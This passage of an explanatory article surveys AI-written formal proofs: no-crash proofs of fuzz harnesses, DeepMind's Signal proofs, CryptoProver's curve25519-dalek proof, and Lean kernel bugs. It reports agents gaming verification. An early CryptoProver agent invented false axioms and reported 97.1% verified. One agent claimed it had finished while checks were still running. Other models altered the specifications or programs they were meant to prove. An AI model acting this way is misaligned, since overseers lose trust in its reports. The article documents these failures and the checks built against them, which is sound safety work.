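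The agents also needed the work split into small pieces. When a model had to translate a statement together with everything it relied on, it never succeeded with more than nine dependencies, and some statements in the book have 61. Theorem therefore gave the agents the translations they had already verified, and each new task added only one statement.

Translation suits this method because the original program determines what the new one must do. Most software has no original to compare with, but many open-source libraries have fuzz tests.

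### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries continuously. Each library comes with one or more harnesses, short functions that take a block of bytes and use it to call the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how a harness becomes a theorem, using a small example library that reads data in pieces. In outline, and with some names changed, its reading function and fuzz test look like this:

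```
read(h, buf, len):
  if h.pos >= h.size: return 0     # nothing left
  if len > h.size: len = h.size    # shorten request
  copy len bytes from h.data + h.pos to buf
  h.pos = h.pos + len

test(input, n):
  h = open(input, n)     # sets size = n, pos = 0
  if h exists:
    read(h, buf, 64)     # buf has room for 64 bytes
    close(h)
```

A fuzzer calls `test` with one input after another. At a million inputs a second, a century would be enough for every input of six bytes but for less than 5% of those with seven. The theorem covers every input below 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. With B for the compiled program, it says in essence that

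$$\forall x.\;\; |x| < 64\,\text{MB} \;\rightarrow\; \forall e.\;\; \text{run}(B, x, e) \text{ ends normally}$$

Here x is the input, and e stands for the operating system's responses and the layout of memory, which can differ from run to run. A run that ends normally doesn't crash, fail an assertion or loop forever. The Hoare triples described earlier would have allowed endless loops.

The example test satisfies this theorem. The copy must not read past the end of the input, so pos + len must be at most size, and it must not write more than 64 bytes into `buf`. The test reads only once, when pos is 0, and `read` shortens the request to the smaller of 64 and n, so both conditions hold for every input.

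But a program that breaks the first condition doesn't necessarily crash. If it reads 16 bytes too far, it often gets whatever is stored there. The system therefore compiles C and C++ code with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, two standard tools that fuzzers already rely on. They insert checks that stop the program when it accesses memory illegally or does something for which the C standard defines no result. With these checks in place, a proof that the program never crashes also proves that it never makes such an error.

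The software people run usually doesn't contain these checks, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. Lim and colleagues mention in passing that the proofs also show that different builds behave alike, which would narrow this gap.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

The original seL4 proof was about C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. But compilers have many bugs, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. A proof about source code also needs a separate formal model for each programming language. A proof about the compiled program avoids both problems. It needs a model of the processor instead, which is usually simpler than a model of a language such as C.

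Anthropic and Theorem compiled each test and its library into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly small instruction set. In Theorem's formal model, the state of the machine consists of the processor's registers, the memory and the current position in the program, and each instruction is a rule for changing that state. Here is a simplified piece of such a program:

```
bnez  t0, report_error   # stop if the check failed
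lbu   a5, 0(a1)          # load the byte at address a1
```

Suppose earlier instructions check the address in register `a1` and set `t0` to 0 if it is valid. Claude then has to prove that `t0` is 0 every time the program reaches the first line. If the two lines are part of a loop, the proof needs an invariant, for example that `a1` always points between the start and the end of the input. The program also has to finish, so the proof needs a quantity that shrinks with every pass, such as the number of bytes left to copy.

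Programs also ask the operating system to do things, such as reserve memory. A second model describes how a Linux process behaves and which responses it can receive. It covers single-threaded programs with, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a fixed memory budget.

The trusted base consists of the harness, the theorem generated from it, the two models, Rocq's kernel, and the computer the kernel runs on. Keles still considers this a huge amount to trust, mainly because of the models. If the processor model described one instruction wrongly, every theorem about a program that uses that instruction could be affected. But all the proofs share the same models, so checking them carefully benefits every library.

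### When a proof fails because of a bug

Suppose the example test had read a 64-byte input 40 bytes at a time. After the first read, `pos` is 40. The second read is also for 40 bytes, and `read` allows it because 40 is less than the total size of 64. It then copies bytes 40 to 80, running 16 bytes past the end.

In the proof, Claude would have to show that pos + len ≤ size, knowing only that pos < size and len ≤ size. These facts aren't enough, and the values 40, 40 and 64 show why. At this point a prover has to work out whether it is missing an invariant or whether the program is wrong. Here the program is wrong, because it should have compared the request with the bytes that remain rather than with the total size. With the limit changed to size − pos, the proof goes through:

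$$pos + len \;\le\; pos + (size - pos) \;=\; size$$

When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library. The system then compiled the patched version and generated a new theorem from it, which Claude had to prove.

This procedure gives the model another way to cheat. It can't edit the theorem, but it can edit the program the theorem is about. If it made `open` always fail, the test would never read anything and the proof would be easy, but it would be a false success like those in the CAPRI experiment. Anthropic and Theorem penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. The extra credit is useful because a good patch to `read` changes the result only when the old version would have read too far, whereas disabling `open` changes it for nearly every input.

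Claude found hundreds of bugs in this way. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Certain inputs could make the library write or read beyond the memory set aside for them. The flaw is now publicly listed as the vulnerability CVE-2026-56132. Claude also found logic errors in some programs.

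Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. Suppose, for example, that a program reserves 128 bytes for each comma in its input and stores the total in a 32-bit number. With 33,554,432 commas the total should be 2³², one more than the largest value that fits, so it wraps around to 0. The program then writes to memory it hasn't reserved. A proof for all inputs below 64 MB has to cover this case, which a test with a thousand commas wouldn't trigger.

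The limit can also leave a bug of the same kind undetected. If the program reserved only 32 bytes per comma, the total would wrap around at 134 million commas, but the theorem doesn't cover inputs that long. Anthropic and Theorem can raise the limit, but they have to generate the theorem again and repeat the proof.

If a library was patched, the theorem holds for the patched version, so users benefit only once the maintainers adopt the change. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications that Claude could not prove, and previously unpublished parts of the trusted base. The count of 239 harnesses with proofs excludes Claude's failures, so it is not a success rate.

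### The size and cost of the proofs

The 239 harnesses belong to 123 libraries, and EconoTimes gives the duration of the work as a few weeks. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines of Rocq, for a program of some 18,000 instructions. That makes it three times as long as the original seL4 proof, although its theorem is much weaker:

| Proof | Lines of proof | Subject | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
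| seL4 | about 200,000 | 8,700 lines of C | The code behaves as its specification prescribes |
| lf-lean | about 215,000 | 6,000 lines of Rocq | The translations are faithful |
| One no-crash proof | about 600,000 | 18,000 RISC-V instructions | The test ends normally on every input below 64 MB |

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both give a total of 180 million lines, while Keles writes of a billion. The 180 million figure is plausible, since 239 proofs at 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million. A billion would mean more than four million lines per proof, but might make sense if it included discarded drafts.

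Nobody has to read these lines, because the kernel checks them. Their number is therefore a poor measure of how much people have to trust, though it does affect how much work it takes to write and check the proofs. The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years also needs care, because Claude's proofs cover far more software but prove much less about it.

Lim and colleagues say that token use and proof reuse both need improvement. Reuse could save many tokens, because libraries often depend on the same components. For example, each of the RISC-V programs contains parts of musl, a small version of the C standard library with functions for tasks such as comparing strings and allocating memory. In lf-lean, the agents could build on each result once they had verified it. Reuse is harder with machine code, because the same function can sit at a different address in each program, and a proof that mentions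 its address in one program may not apply to another.

The same difficulty arises whenever a library changes. The theorem is about one compiled program, so a new release needs a new theorem and a new or repaired proof. Generating the theorem is easy, and an ordinary update doesn't require anyone to rethink it, whereas Wang had to rethink the theorem for CertiGC. Repairing the proof could still be a lot of work. Even small changes to the Safe wallet meant updating instruction positions throughout its proof. An agent can make such edits, but a library with monthly releases would need them every month for each of its tests.

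### Proofs of more than the absence of crashes

A program can give only wrong answers without ever crashing. A library that read every number in a data file as 0 could still satisfy a simple no-crash theorem. Keles therefore wants people to name a program's verified properties instead of calling the whole program verified.

Some fuzz tests check more than this. A common test for a compression library compresses the input, decompresses the result and stops with an error if the two don't match. Proving that this test never fails establishes that

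$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$$

for every input x below the limit. This is a useful guarantee, and it comes from the harness without any extra specification. But a "compressor" that simply copied its input would satisfy it too, and so would one that used a format no other program can read.

OpenNET reports that for zlib, a compression format used in many programs, Claude went beyond proving the absence of crashes and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard. Such a theorem can't come from a fuzz test alone, because it requires translating the standard into a formal specification. A mistake in that translation can make the theorem wrong or too weak.

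The project also included a new interpreter for part of Python, generated in Rust. Claude used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to prove that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. CPython is a large C program, so the proof has to refer to a formal description of its behavior, which could be wrong.

The project tested the description by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases. This is good evidence for the kinds of programs that the generator produces, but it can't show that the description is right for every Python program. The interpreter's overall guarantee therefore rests partly on proof and partly on testing.

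### Calls that the test never makes

The theorem about the example library's fuzz test is true even though the library has a bug, because the test reads only once and the bug appears on the second read. The library is meant for reading longer files in pieces, and any program that does this would hit the bug. Lim and colleagues say that fuzz harnesses typically follow one fixed sequence of calls because they are designed to feed a library random bytes efficiently.

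The test also always requests 64 bytes, starts at position 0 and opens only one stream at a time. The proof does not cover other request sizes or two streams open together.

Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of test, which they call a verification harness. It uses the input bytes to choose a sequence of calls, such as open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close. A theorem about all inputs then covers all such sequences up to the size limit, and trying to prove it for the example library would expose the bug.

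The harness must exclude calls that the library doesn't allow. For example, if a program crashes because it reads from a stream it has already closed, the bug is in the program, not the library. The researchers' AI agents extract the rules for correct use from the code and documentation, and express the permitted order of calls in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. Other agents write the harness, and the system checks it against these rules. The researchers have produced harnesses for 29 libraries and reviewed them by hand.

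This requires some of the judgement that the original method avoided. If the rules are too loose, the theorem is false even for a correct library. Rules that are too strict exclude legitimate uses of the library, and readers can't detect the omission from the proof. The original fuzz tests are narrow, but developers wrote them before anyone was working on a proof, so they didn't design them to make a theorem easier to prove.

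The new harnesses are also harder to verify. A proof about a fixed sequence of three calls can follow the program from start to finish, but a proof about an arbitrary sequence needs an invariant that holds between any two calls, such as that pos never exceeds size in any open stream. Lim and colleagues have released their harnesses as open challenges for AI provers.

Their example library is invented, so it shows that a true theorem can miss a serious bug, but not how often this happens in the 123 real libraries. Proving even some of the 29 new harnesses would help answer that.

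### From RISC-V to the computers people use

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Anthropic acknowledges that most use x86 or ARM processors and link the libraries dynamically with glibc, a larger version of the C standard library. A dynamically linked program loads its libraries when it starts, so the code that runs depends on what is installed on the computer. The RISC-V programs are static, with all their code in one file.

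A bug in a library's C code will often affect the versions for other processors too, so a RISC-V proof is useful evidence about them. But the RISC-V theorem doesn't cover code that some libraries include only for other processors, or mistakes that a compiler might make on x86 but not on RISC-V.

The security companies Zellic and V12 are trying to produce such proofs directly for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) uses the function that compares two strings to show how much harder this is. In musl for RISC-V, the function has 14 instructions, including four jumps. The glibc version for the project's processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, and was written by hand for speed. The proof must cover this function because glibc calls it while starting up, before the user's program runs. A plain C program executes about ten times as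 many different instructions before its main function on x86 with glibc as it does on RISC-V with musl.

The project began in September 2026, and by the end of October it had a Lean proof that covers complete runs of an x86 program linked with glibc. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind. The proof assumes one specific processor and an operating system that always grants requests for memory, and it does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up. Like Claude's proofs, it covers only static programs with a single thread.

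*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the compiled ARM code of the messaging app Signal. Programs with several threads are a different problem, because the threads can interleave their steps in a vast number of ways and one thread can change data while another is using it. Many servers and browsers use these libraries in multithreaded programs, and a proof about a single-threaded test doesn't rule out errors that arise there.

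## AlphaProof Code's proofs about Signal's compiled code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about message secrecy, which a proof that an app never crashes does not establish. Its system AlphaProof Code proved in Lean that a small program built from libsignal, the Signal app's library, protects messages between two people, provided that the underlying cryptography is secure. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

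### Forward secrecy and recovery from a theft

Signal's protocol has two parts. In the handshake, PQXDH, two phones agree on a secret key without sending it over the network. The Triple Ratchet then produces a new key for every message. The simplest kind of ratchet feeds the current key kᵢ into a one-way function F, which returns the next key and a separate key mᵢ for encrypting message i:

$$(k_{i+1},\, m_i) = F(k_i)$$

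The phone deletes kᵢ and mᵢ once it has used them. Someone who copies its keys after message 100 therefore gets k₁₀₁, but can't run F backwards to find m₁₀₀. Messages sent before the theft stay secret, a property called forward secrecy.

The thief can still run F forwards and compute every later key. To prevent this, the phones regularly agree on fresh secrets that an eavesdropper can't work out, and mix them into the calculation. Once the calculation includes a secret the thief doesn't know, new messages are safe again, which is called post-compromise security. The Triple Ratchet has two mechanisms for refreshing the keys, one of which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

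AlphaProof Code proved both properties. It also proved that the key from the handshake stays secret and that messages are authenticated, which means that a message that appears to come from a contact really does. There are ten theorems in all, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026).

### Two models of the attacker

A theorem about secrecy depends on what the attacker can do. AlphaProof Code used two standard models of the attacker. *ProVerif Verification*, positive-intentions' documentation for another implementation of Signal's protocol, explains that in the symbolic model, the attacker can intercept, change and send messages but can't break the cryptography. The attacker can read an encrypted message only with the right key.

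An attacker can still succeed in this model if the protocol has a logical flaw. Suppose two phones exchange public keys without checking whose keys they are. An attacker between them can replace both keys, agree on a separate secret with each phone, and read every message before passing it on, all without breaking any encryption. A symbolic proof of secrecy rules out all attacks of this kind.

The computational model is closer to reality. Messages are strings of bits, and the attacker is any program with a realistic amount of computing time, which might guess a key by luck. Theorems in this model are therefore about probabilities. For example, the attacker might have to work out which of two known messages a phone has encrypted. A typical theorem limits how much better than a coin toss the attacker can do:

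$$\text{advantage} \;\le\; \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n$$

Each ε measures how well an attacker could break one building block, such as the encryption function. The proof shows that the protocol adds no further weakness, but it doesn't show that the ε's are small. Cryptographers believe they are small mainly because long efforts to break these building blocks have failed.

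EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. A separate proof in the more idealised symbolic model covers the handshake against a future quantum computer, which could decrypt messages recorded today.

### From the protocol to ARM instructions

Most earlier proofs about protocols like Signal's stop at the design. A program can implement a secure design badly, for instance by using the same message key twice. So a second proof has to show that the program only does what the design allows. With B for the compiled program, M for the protocol model and A for the runs in which an attacker succeeds, the argument in outline is

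$$\text{runs}(B) \subseteq \text{runs}(M) \;\wedge\; \text{runs}(M) \cap A = \emptyset \;\;\rightarrow\;\; \text{runs}(B) \cap A = \emptyset$$

The first condition is about the code and the second is about the protocol. In the computational model, the second condition becomes a bound on the attacker's chance of success.

To state the first condition, Chaudhuri and colleagues needed a formal model of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set. They used the standard Rust compiler to compile libsignal 0.105.4 and spqr, a library for the quantum-resistant ratchet, into a small command-line program for Linux that sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages.

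Like the RISC-V proofs, proofs about this executable don't depend on the compiler. This matters in cryptography because a compiler can remove an instruction that wipes a key from memory if nothing reads that memory afterwards. The source code would still contain the instruction, so a proof about the source code would not reveal the problem. However, Leip points out that each proof takes more work.

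### 6.5 million lines of proof

People and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon then wrote the proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it established the approved specification. The agents then audited the result and flagged about 1% of it for people to review again. The project took four weeks.

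Published figures for the proof's length differ. The short description attached to Kohli and Chaudhuri's web page gives "over three million lines". The text of the announcement itself, as quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), gives more than six million, and the technical report by Chaudhuri and colleagues gives about 6.5 million. The technical report's figure is the best one to use because it comes from the most detailed source and agrees with the announcement. It makes the proof more than 30 times as long as the original seL4 proof.

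People need to read only the specifications and ARM semantics that the proofs rely on, which Chaudhuri and colleagues put at about 26,000 lines. A commenter on Schneier's post estimated that a 350-page paperback has about 10,000 lines. By that measure, the 26,000 lines would fill about 900 pages. A mistake in a single definition in them could undermine a theorem.

The 1% that the agents picked out must be different from the trusted part, because 1% of 6.5 million lines is 65,000, and the whole trusted part is smaller than that. If people did read every specification, the agents' selection is only an extra precaution. But if people had relied on it to find the lines that matter, an agent that overlooked one could have left a bad assumption in place.

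### Putting two old bugs back

AlphaProof Code found no new vulnerabilities in the code it covered. To test whether it would have detected one, the team restored two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long ago, each in a test version of the program. EconoTimes reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

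A proof that the program is insecure is more informative than a failed attempt to prove it secure, which might only mean that the prover wasn't good enough. Refuting the statement that no attacker ever learns a message requires proving that some attack succeeds.

The test also provides evidence about the specification. In the garbage collector CertiGC, a leftover condition excluded the situation that the new code was meant to handle. If Signal's theorems contained a similar condition, a buggy program might satisfy them as easily as a correct one. The test shows that the symbolic theorems are strong enough to exclude the two restored bugs, but two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew about both beforehand. A larger collection of old and artificial bugs would better show what the specification misses, especially if it were also used to test the computational theorems.

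### What the proofs leave out

The theorems cover only libsignal's sessions between two people. They exclude group chats, the use of one account on several devices, and key generation, where mistakes can be disastrous. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* mentions a faulty change to Debian's version of the encryption library OpenSSL that made keys guessable. A proof that assumes properly random keys would not detect such a fault.

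The proofs also do not cover side channels. If decryption took slightly longer when a certain bit of the key was 1, an attacker with a precise clock might recover that bit, even though the program computed everything correctly.

Chaudhuri and colleagues did not verify the Android and iOS apps directly. According to VPNLab.io, they expect the results to carry over if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. That is plausible, but the theorems are about one Linux executable, and compiling the library for a phone can produce different instructions. The apps also display messages unencrypted, so no proof about the protocol protects someone whose phone is under another person's control. WhatsApp uses Signal's protocol too, but the project did not cover its software.

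Another project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust source code (Lean FRO, 2026). It is a joint effort by Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The project uses Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean. Proofs about source code depend on the translation and the compiler being right, but they don't have to be redone for every type of processor.

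### Proving the arithmetic underneath

The Signal theorems rely on cryptographic building blocks, whose code must also be correct. One library Signal uses for them is curve25519-dalek. According to the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek*, thousands of projects use this Rust library for key agreement, digital signatures and similar tasks. CryptoProver, the system presented in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, wrote a new proof that the library's code computes the right results.

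The library calculates with whole numbers modulo P = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Such numbers don't fit into one processor register, so the code stores each of them in several pieces. The proof has to show that operations on the pieces give the same results as operations on the numbers. In simplified form, the statement for addition looks like this:

```
proof fn addition_is_right(x: Element, y: Element)
  ensures
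    number(add(x, y))
      == (number(x) + number(y)) % P
{
  admit();    // proof still missing
}
```

Here `number` converts the pieces back into the number they represent. The command `admit()` makes the verifier accept the statement without proof, and CryptoProver has to replace that command with an actual proof.

The result depends on the Verus verifier and its automatic solver being correct, while Lean's small kernel checks AlphaProof Code's proofs. The result is about the Rust source code, so it also depends on the compiler being correct.

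People supplied the code, the contracts of the library's public functions and a trusted library of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms. The agent could not change any of these and had to write everything else, including the intermediate specifications.

An agent that writes its own intermediate specifications could choose weak ones that are easy to prove, but this would make its overall task harder as long as the contracts and the trusted library stay fixed. Suppose it weakened the statement about addition to say only that the result is less than P. The proof of the contract for a public function that uses addition would then fail, because it requires the exact value of the result.

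### Eleven invented axioms

Verus accepts axioms without proof, so an agent can add one instead of proving a statement. An early version of CryptoProver did this even though its instructions forbade it. That version started from a copy of curve25519-dalek with 1,178 missing proofs. After 52 hours and $1,452, it reported that 97.1% of the library's proof conditions were verified.

An audit then found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms that the agent had made up, 10 of which were false. One stated, without any preconditions, that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Two different strings would then both be the compressed form of the same point and hence equal, a contradiction from which Verus can prove anything. Five other proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs elsewhere.

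A program enforced the rule against changing the specification, and the agent followed it in all 451 rounds. The agent broke two other rules, against adding axioms and against damaging other modules, which existed only as instructions in the prompt. The researchers traced the invented axioms to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record. In new sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

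They then enforced the rules with eight automatic checks. The checks compare the specification and the axioms with copies the agent can't edit, retest every file the agent has changed, and reject any round in which it reads source code from the project's history. Each attempt at a module also begins in a new session.

### An agent that stopped too early

With these checks in place, CryptoProver completed the proof of curve25519-dalek using Claude Fable 5. The researchers repeated the task with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a baseline, they also gave it to Claude Fable 5 in the coding tool Claude Code, with the same written rules but without CryptoProver's control program, special tools and checks:

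| Run | Time | Cost | Result for the whole library |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoProver, Claude Fable 5 | 11.4 hours | $466.99 | 2,031 checks passed, no errors |
| CryptoProver, Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3 hours | $856.55 | 2,114 checks passed, no errors |
| Claude Code alone, Claude Fable 5 | 7.4 hours | $1,117.17 | 5 compiler errors and 2 failed checks |

The first run left the executable code unchanged and contained 48 axioms, all from the trusted library. The number of checks depends partly on how an agent divides its proof, so the higher count for Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't mean it proved more.

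The baseline agent stopped and reported that it had finished while a check of the whole library was still running. Its last completed checks had each covered a single module. Several copies of the agent had worked in parallel, and combining their code had introduced compiler errors. The count of seven errors may understate the remaining work, because code that doesn't compile can keep Verus from finding further failures. The comparison consists of one run on each side, so it can't show which part of CryptoProver made the difference.

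The library's developers needed three people and five months for their own proof. CryptoProver's 11.4 hours exclude the preparation, in which people wrote the contracts and the trusted library, divided the work into modules and decided in which order to prove them. The five months are also calendar time rather than hours worked, so the two figures don't show that CryptoProver is hundreds of times faster.

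CryptoProver also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that nobody had verified before. The researchers first wrote a formal specification of the cipher from its published standard and validated it independently. Claude Opus 4.8 then completed the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14. Writing and validating the specification was probably most of the work.

### How much people have to specify

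The Signal project has 250 lines of proof for every trusted line. This ratio is a poor measure of how much proof people get for each line they have to check, partly because it rises if an agent writes long-winded proofs. For example, CryptoProver's proof of curve25519-dalek has less than half as many lines as the developers' own. If both proofs rest on the same contracts and trusted library, CryptoProver's ratio is less than half as high, even though people had to specify just as much.

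The 26,000 trusted lines also include the model of the ARM processor. Leip describes such a model as a one-time effort, since later proofs about other programs can reuse it. If the model made up half of the total, a figure chosen only for illustration, a second protocol of similar complexity would need only 13,000 new lines, and the ratio for that project would double without any improvement in the prover.

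How much people have to specify depends mostly on what they want to guarantee. Specifying that addition is correct takes one equation, once the numbers have been defined. Specifying secrecy takes a model of the attacker and a description of exactly which keys the attacker may have stolen and when. In the RISC-V proofs for open-source libraries, the statement to prove about each program came from existing fuzz tests. The length of a proof depends largely on the code, because a short statement about a large program can need a very long proof.

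With CryptoProver, people didn't have to write the intermediate specifications, which is its clearest contribution to this question. Most of the effort in the larger stage of the seL4 proof went into invariants, which are much the same kind of statement. If agents can find such statements reliably, people can concentrate on the top-level contracts and the trusted library. But curve25519-dalek is a favourable case. The researchers chose it partly because a human proof already existed, so they knew that the contracts and trusted library were sufficient. In a new project, someone would have to find out whether they were.

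AlphaProof Code's agents also helped to write the top-level specifications, which people then reviewed. This saves more labour, but it makes the result depend more on the review. VPNLab.io quotes Chaudhuri as saying that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can scale to all software. Google attributes part of the difficulty to the computing power the method needs.

The two results also don't form a single proof about Signal. AlphaProof Code's is a set of Lean theorems about ARM instructions, and CryptoProver's is a Verus proof about Rust source code. To combine them, someone would have to state in one system what each building block must do and show that the compiled code does it, and people would have to review those statements as well. CryptoProver's proof also doesn't establish that the cryptography is secure or that the code is free of timing leaks.

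## Checking what an AI-written proof establishes

Nobody is going to read all 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal. People rely on Lean's kernel to check the proofs and on experts to read the theorems, and both safeguards had problems in 2026. In July the kernel accepted an invalid proof. In October OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, and for some of them the accompanying Lean code left out the main theorem.

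### The bug in Lean's kernel

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no skipped steps, but it worked only because of a bug in the kernel.

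Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the bug a week later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The bug affected data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler form, and in some cases the translation dropped a part that the kernel had not yet checked. An invalid expression in that part could lead to a proof of False, from which any statement follows. Lean's underlying logic was sound, but the program that implements it lacked a check.

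On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

Proofs written in the usual way could not trigger the bug, because Lean checks definitions before it passes them to the kernel. Only a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel could trigger it. Lean lets users write such programs, so an AI agent can write them too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug also affected comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. A different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, did not affect comparator, according to Lean's release notes of July 22.

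### Whether a second checker helps

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs written in Rust. nanoda doesn't have the kernel's bug, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before the kernel bug became known, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

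Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is sceptical of independent proof checkers. Paulson knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and compares storing proofs for them to towing a spare car that breaks down too. But two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher, using an AI that specialises in cybersecurity, had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's observation may still stand, because these mistakes came from deliberate searches for bugs rather than from false theorems that someone had relied on. Even so, the results suggest that an up-to-date second checker gives real protection. Paulson also acknowledges that Isabelle, which stores no proofs, has had soundness bugs of its own.

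A more thorough remedy is to verify the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of False unless set theory is inconsistent. Lean's official kernel checked this theorem, which makes the argument slightly circular. Lean's compiler could also introduce an error, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A single command now checks a project with the official kernel and four others.

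Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, and another project has over 50 million. De Moura says the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to developments of this size.

So far the danger from kernel bugs seems to be mostly theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. But models have made unauthorised changes to what they were supposed to prove, as in six of CAPRI's repairs, and no kernel can detect that.

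### Four questions about OpenAI's Lean code

OpenAI used an internal model to produce 722 mathematics papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Around 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it will add more formal proofs as it obtains them.

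Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes the use of Lean, discusses the release in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. This is weak evidence that formal proofs help, since the retractions had a common cause and more than half of the released papers had no Lean code.

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean project:

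| Question | What a good answer rules out | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | A theorem about something else | Read the statement and the definitions it uses |
| Does the code compile? | Broken code | Run Lean on it |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Gaps, extra axioms and altered definitions | Use comparator |
| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | An invalid proof that the kernel accepts | Use other kernels as well |

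Compiling the code can take a lot of memory. Buzzard's own computer ran out when compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic had to provide a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, because unknown Lean code can, for example, delete files.

A file that compiles in Lean may still lack a complete proof, because Lean only prints a warning when a proof is skipped with the command `sorry`. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom that proves anything, so a list of the axioms a theorem depends on shows both skipped proofs and invented axioms like CryptoProver's. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

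An altered definition doesn't appear in that list. Suppose a theorem says that there are infinitely many primes, but the file defines "prime" to mean any odd number. The proof is then easy and needs no unusual axioms. Comparator guards against this by checking the AI's solution against a trusted file that contains the statement with the right definitions. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the solution has to prove the same statement using only axioms the user has allowed. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, and puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

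### When the statement is wrong

The trusted file still has to contain the right statement. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers a, b and c is false, because ℕ includes 0 in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the theorem weaker is more dangerous. If the statement covered only n = 3, Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof would establish only a case that mathematicians settled long ago.

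The same distinction matters for a much larger theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean. Understanding the statement means reading around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who has carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the list had left out a group, the theorem would be false. But if a definition let in too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

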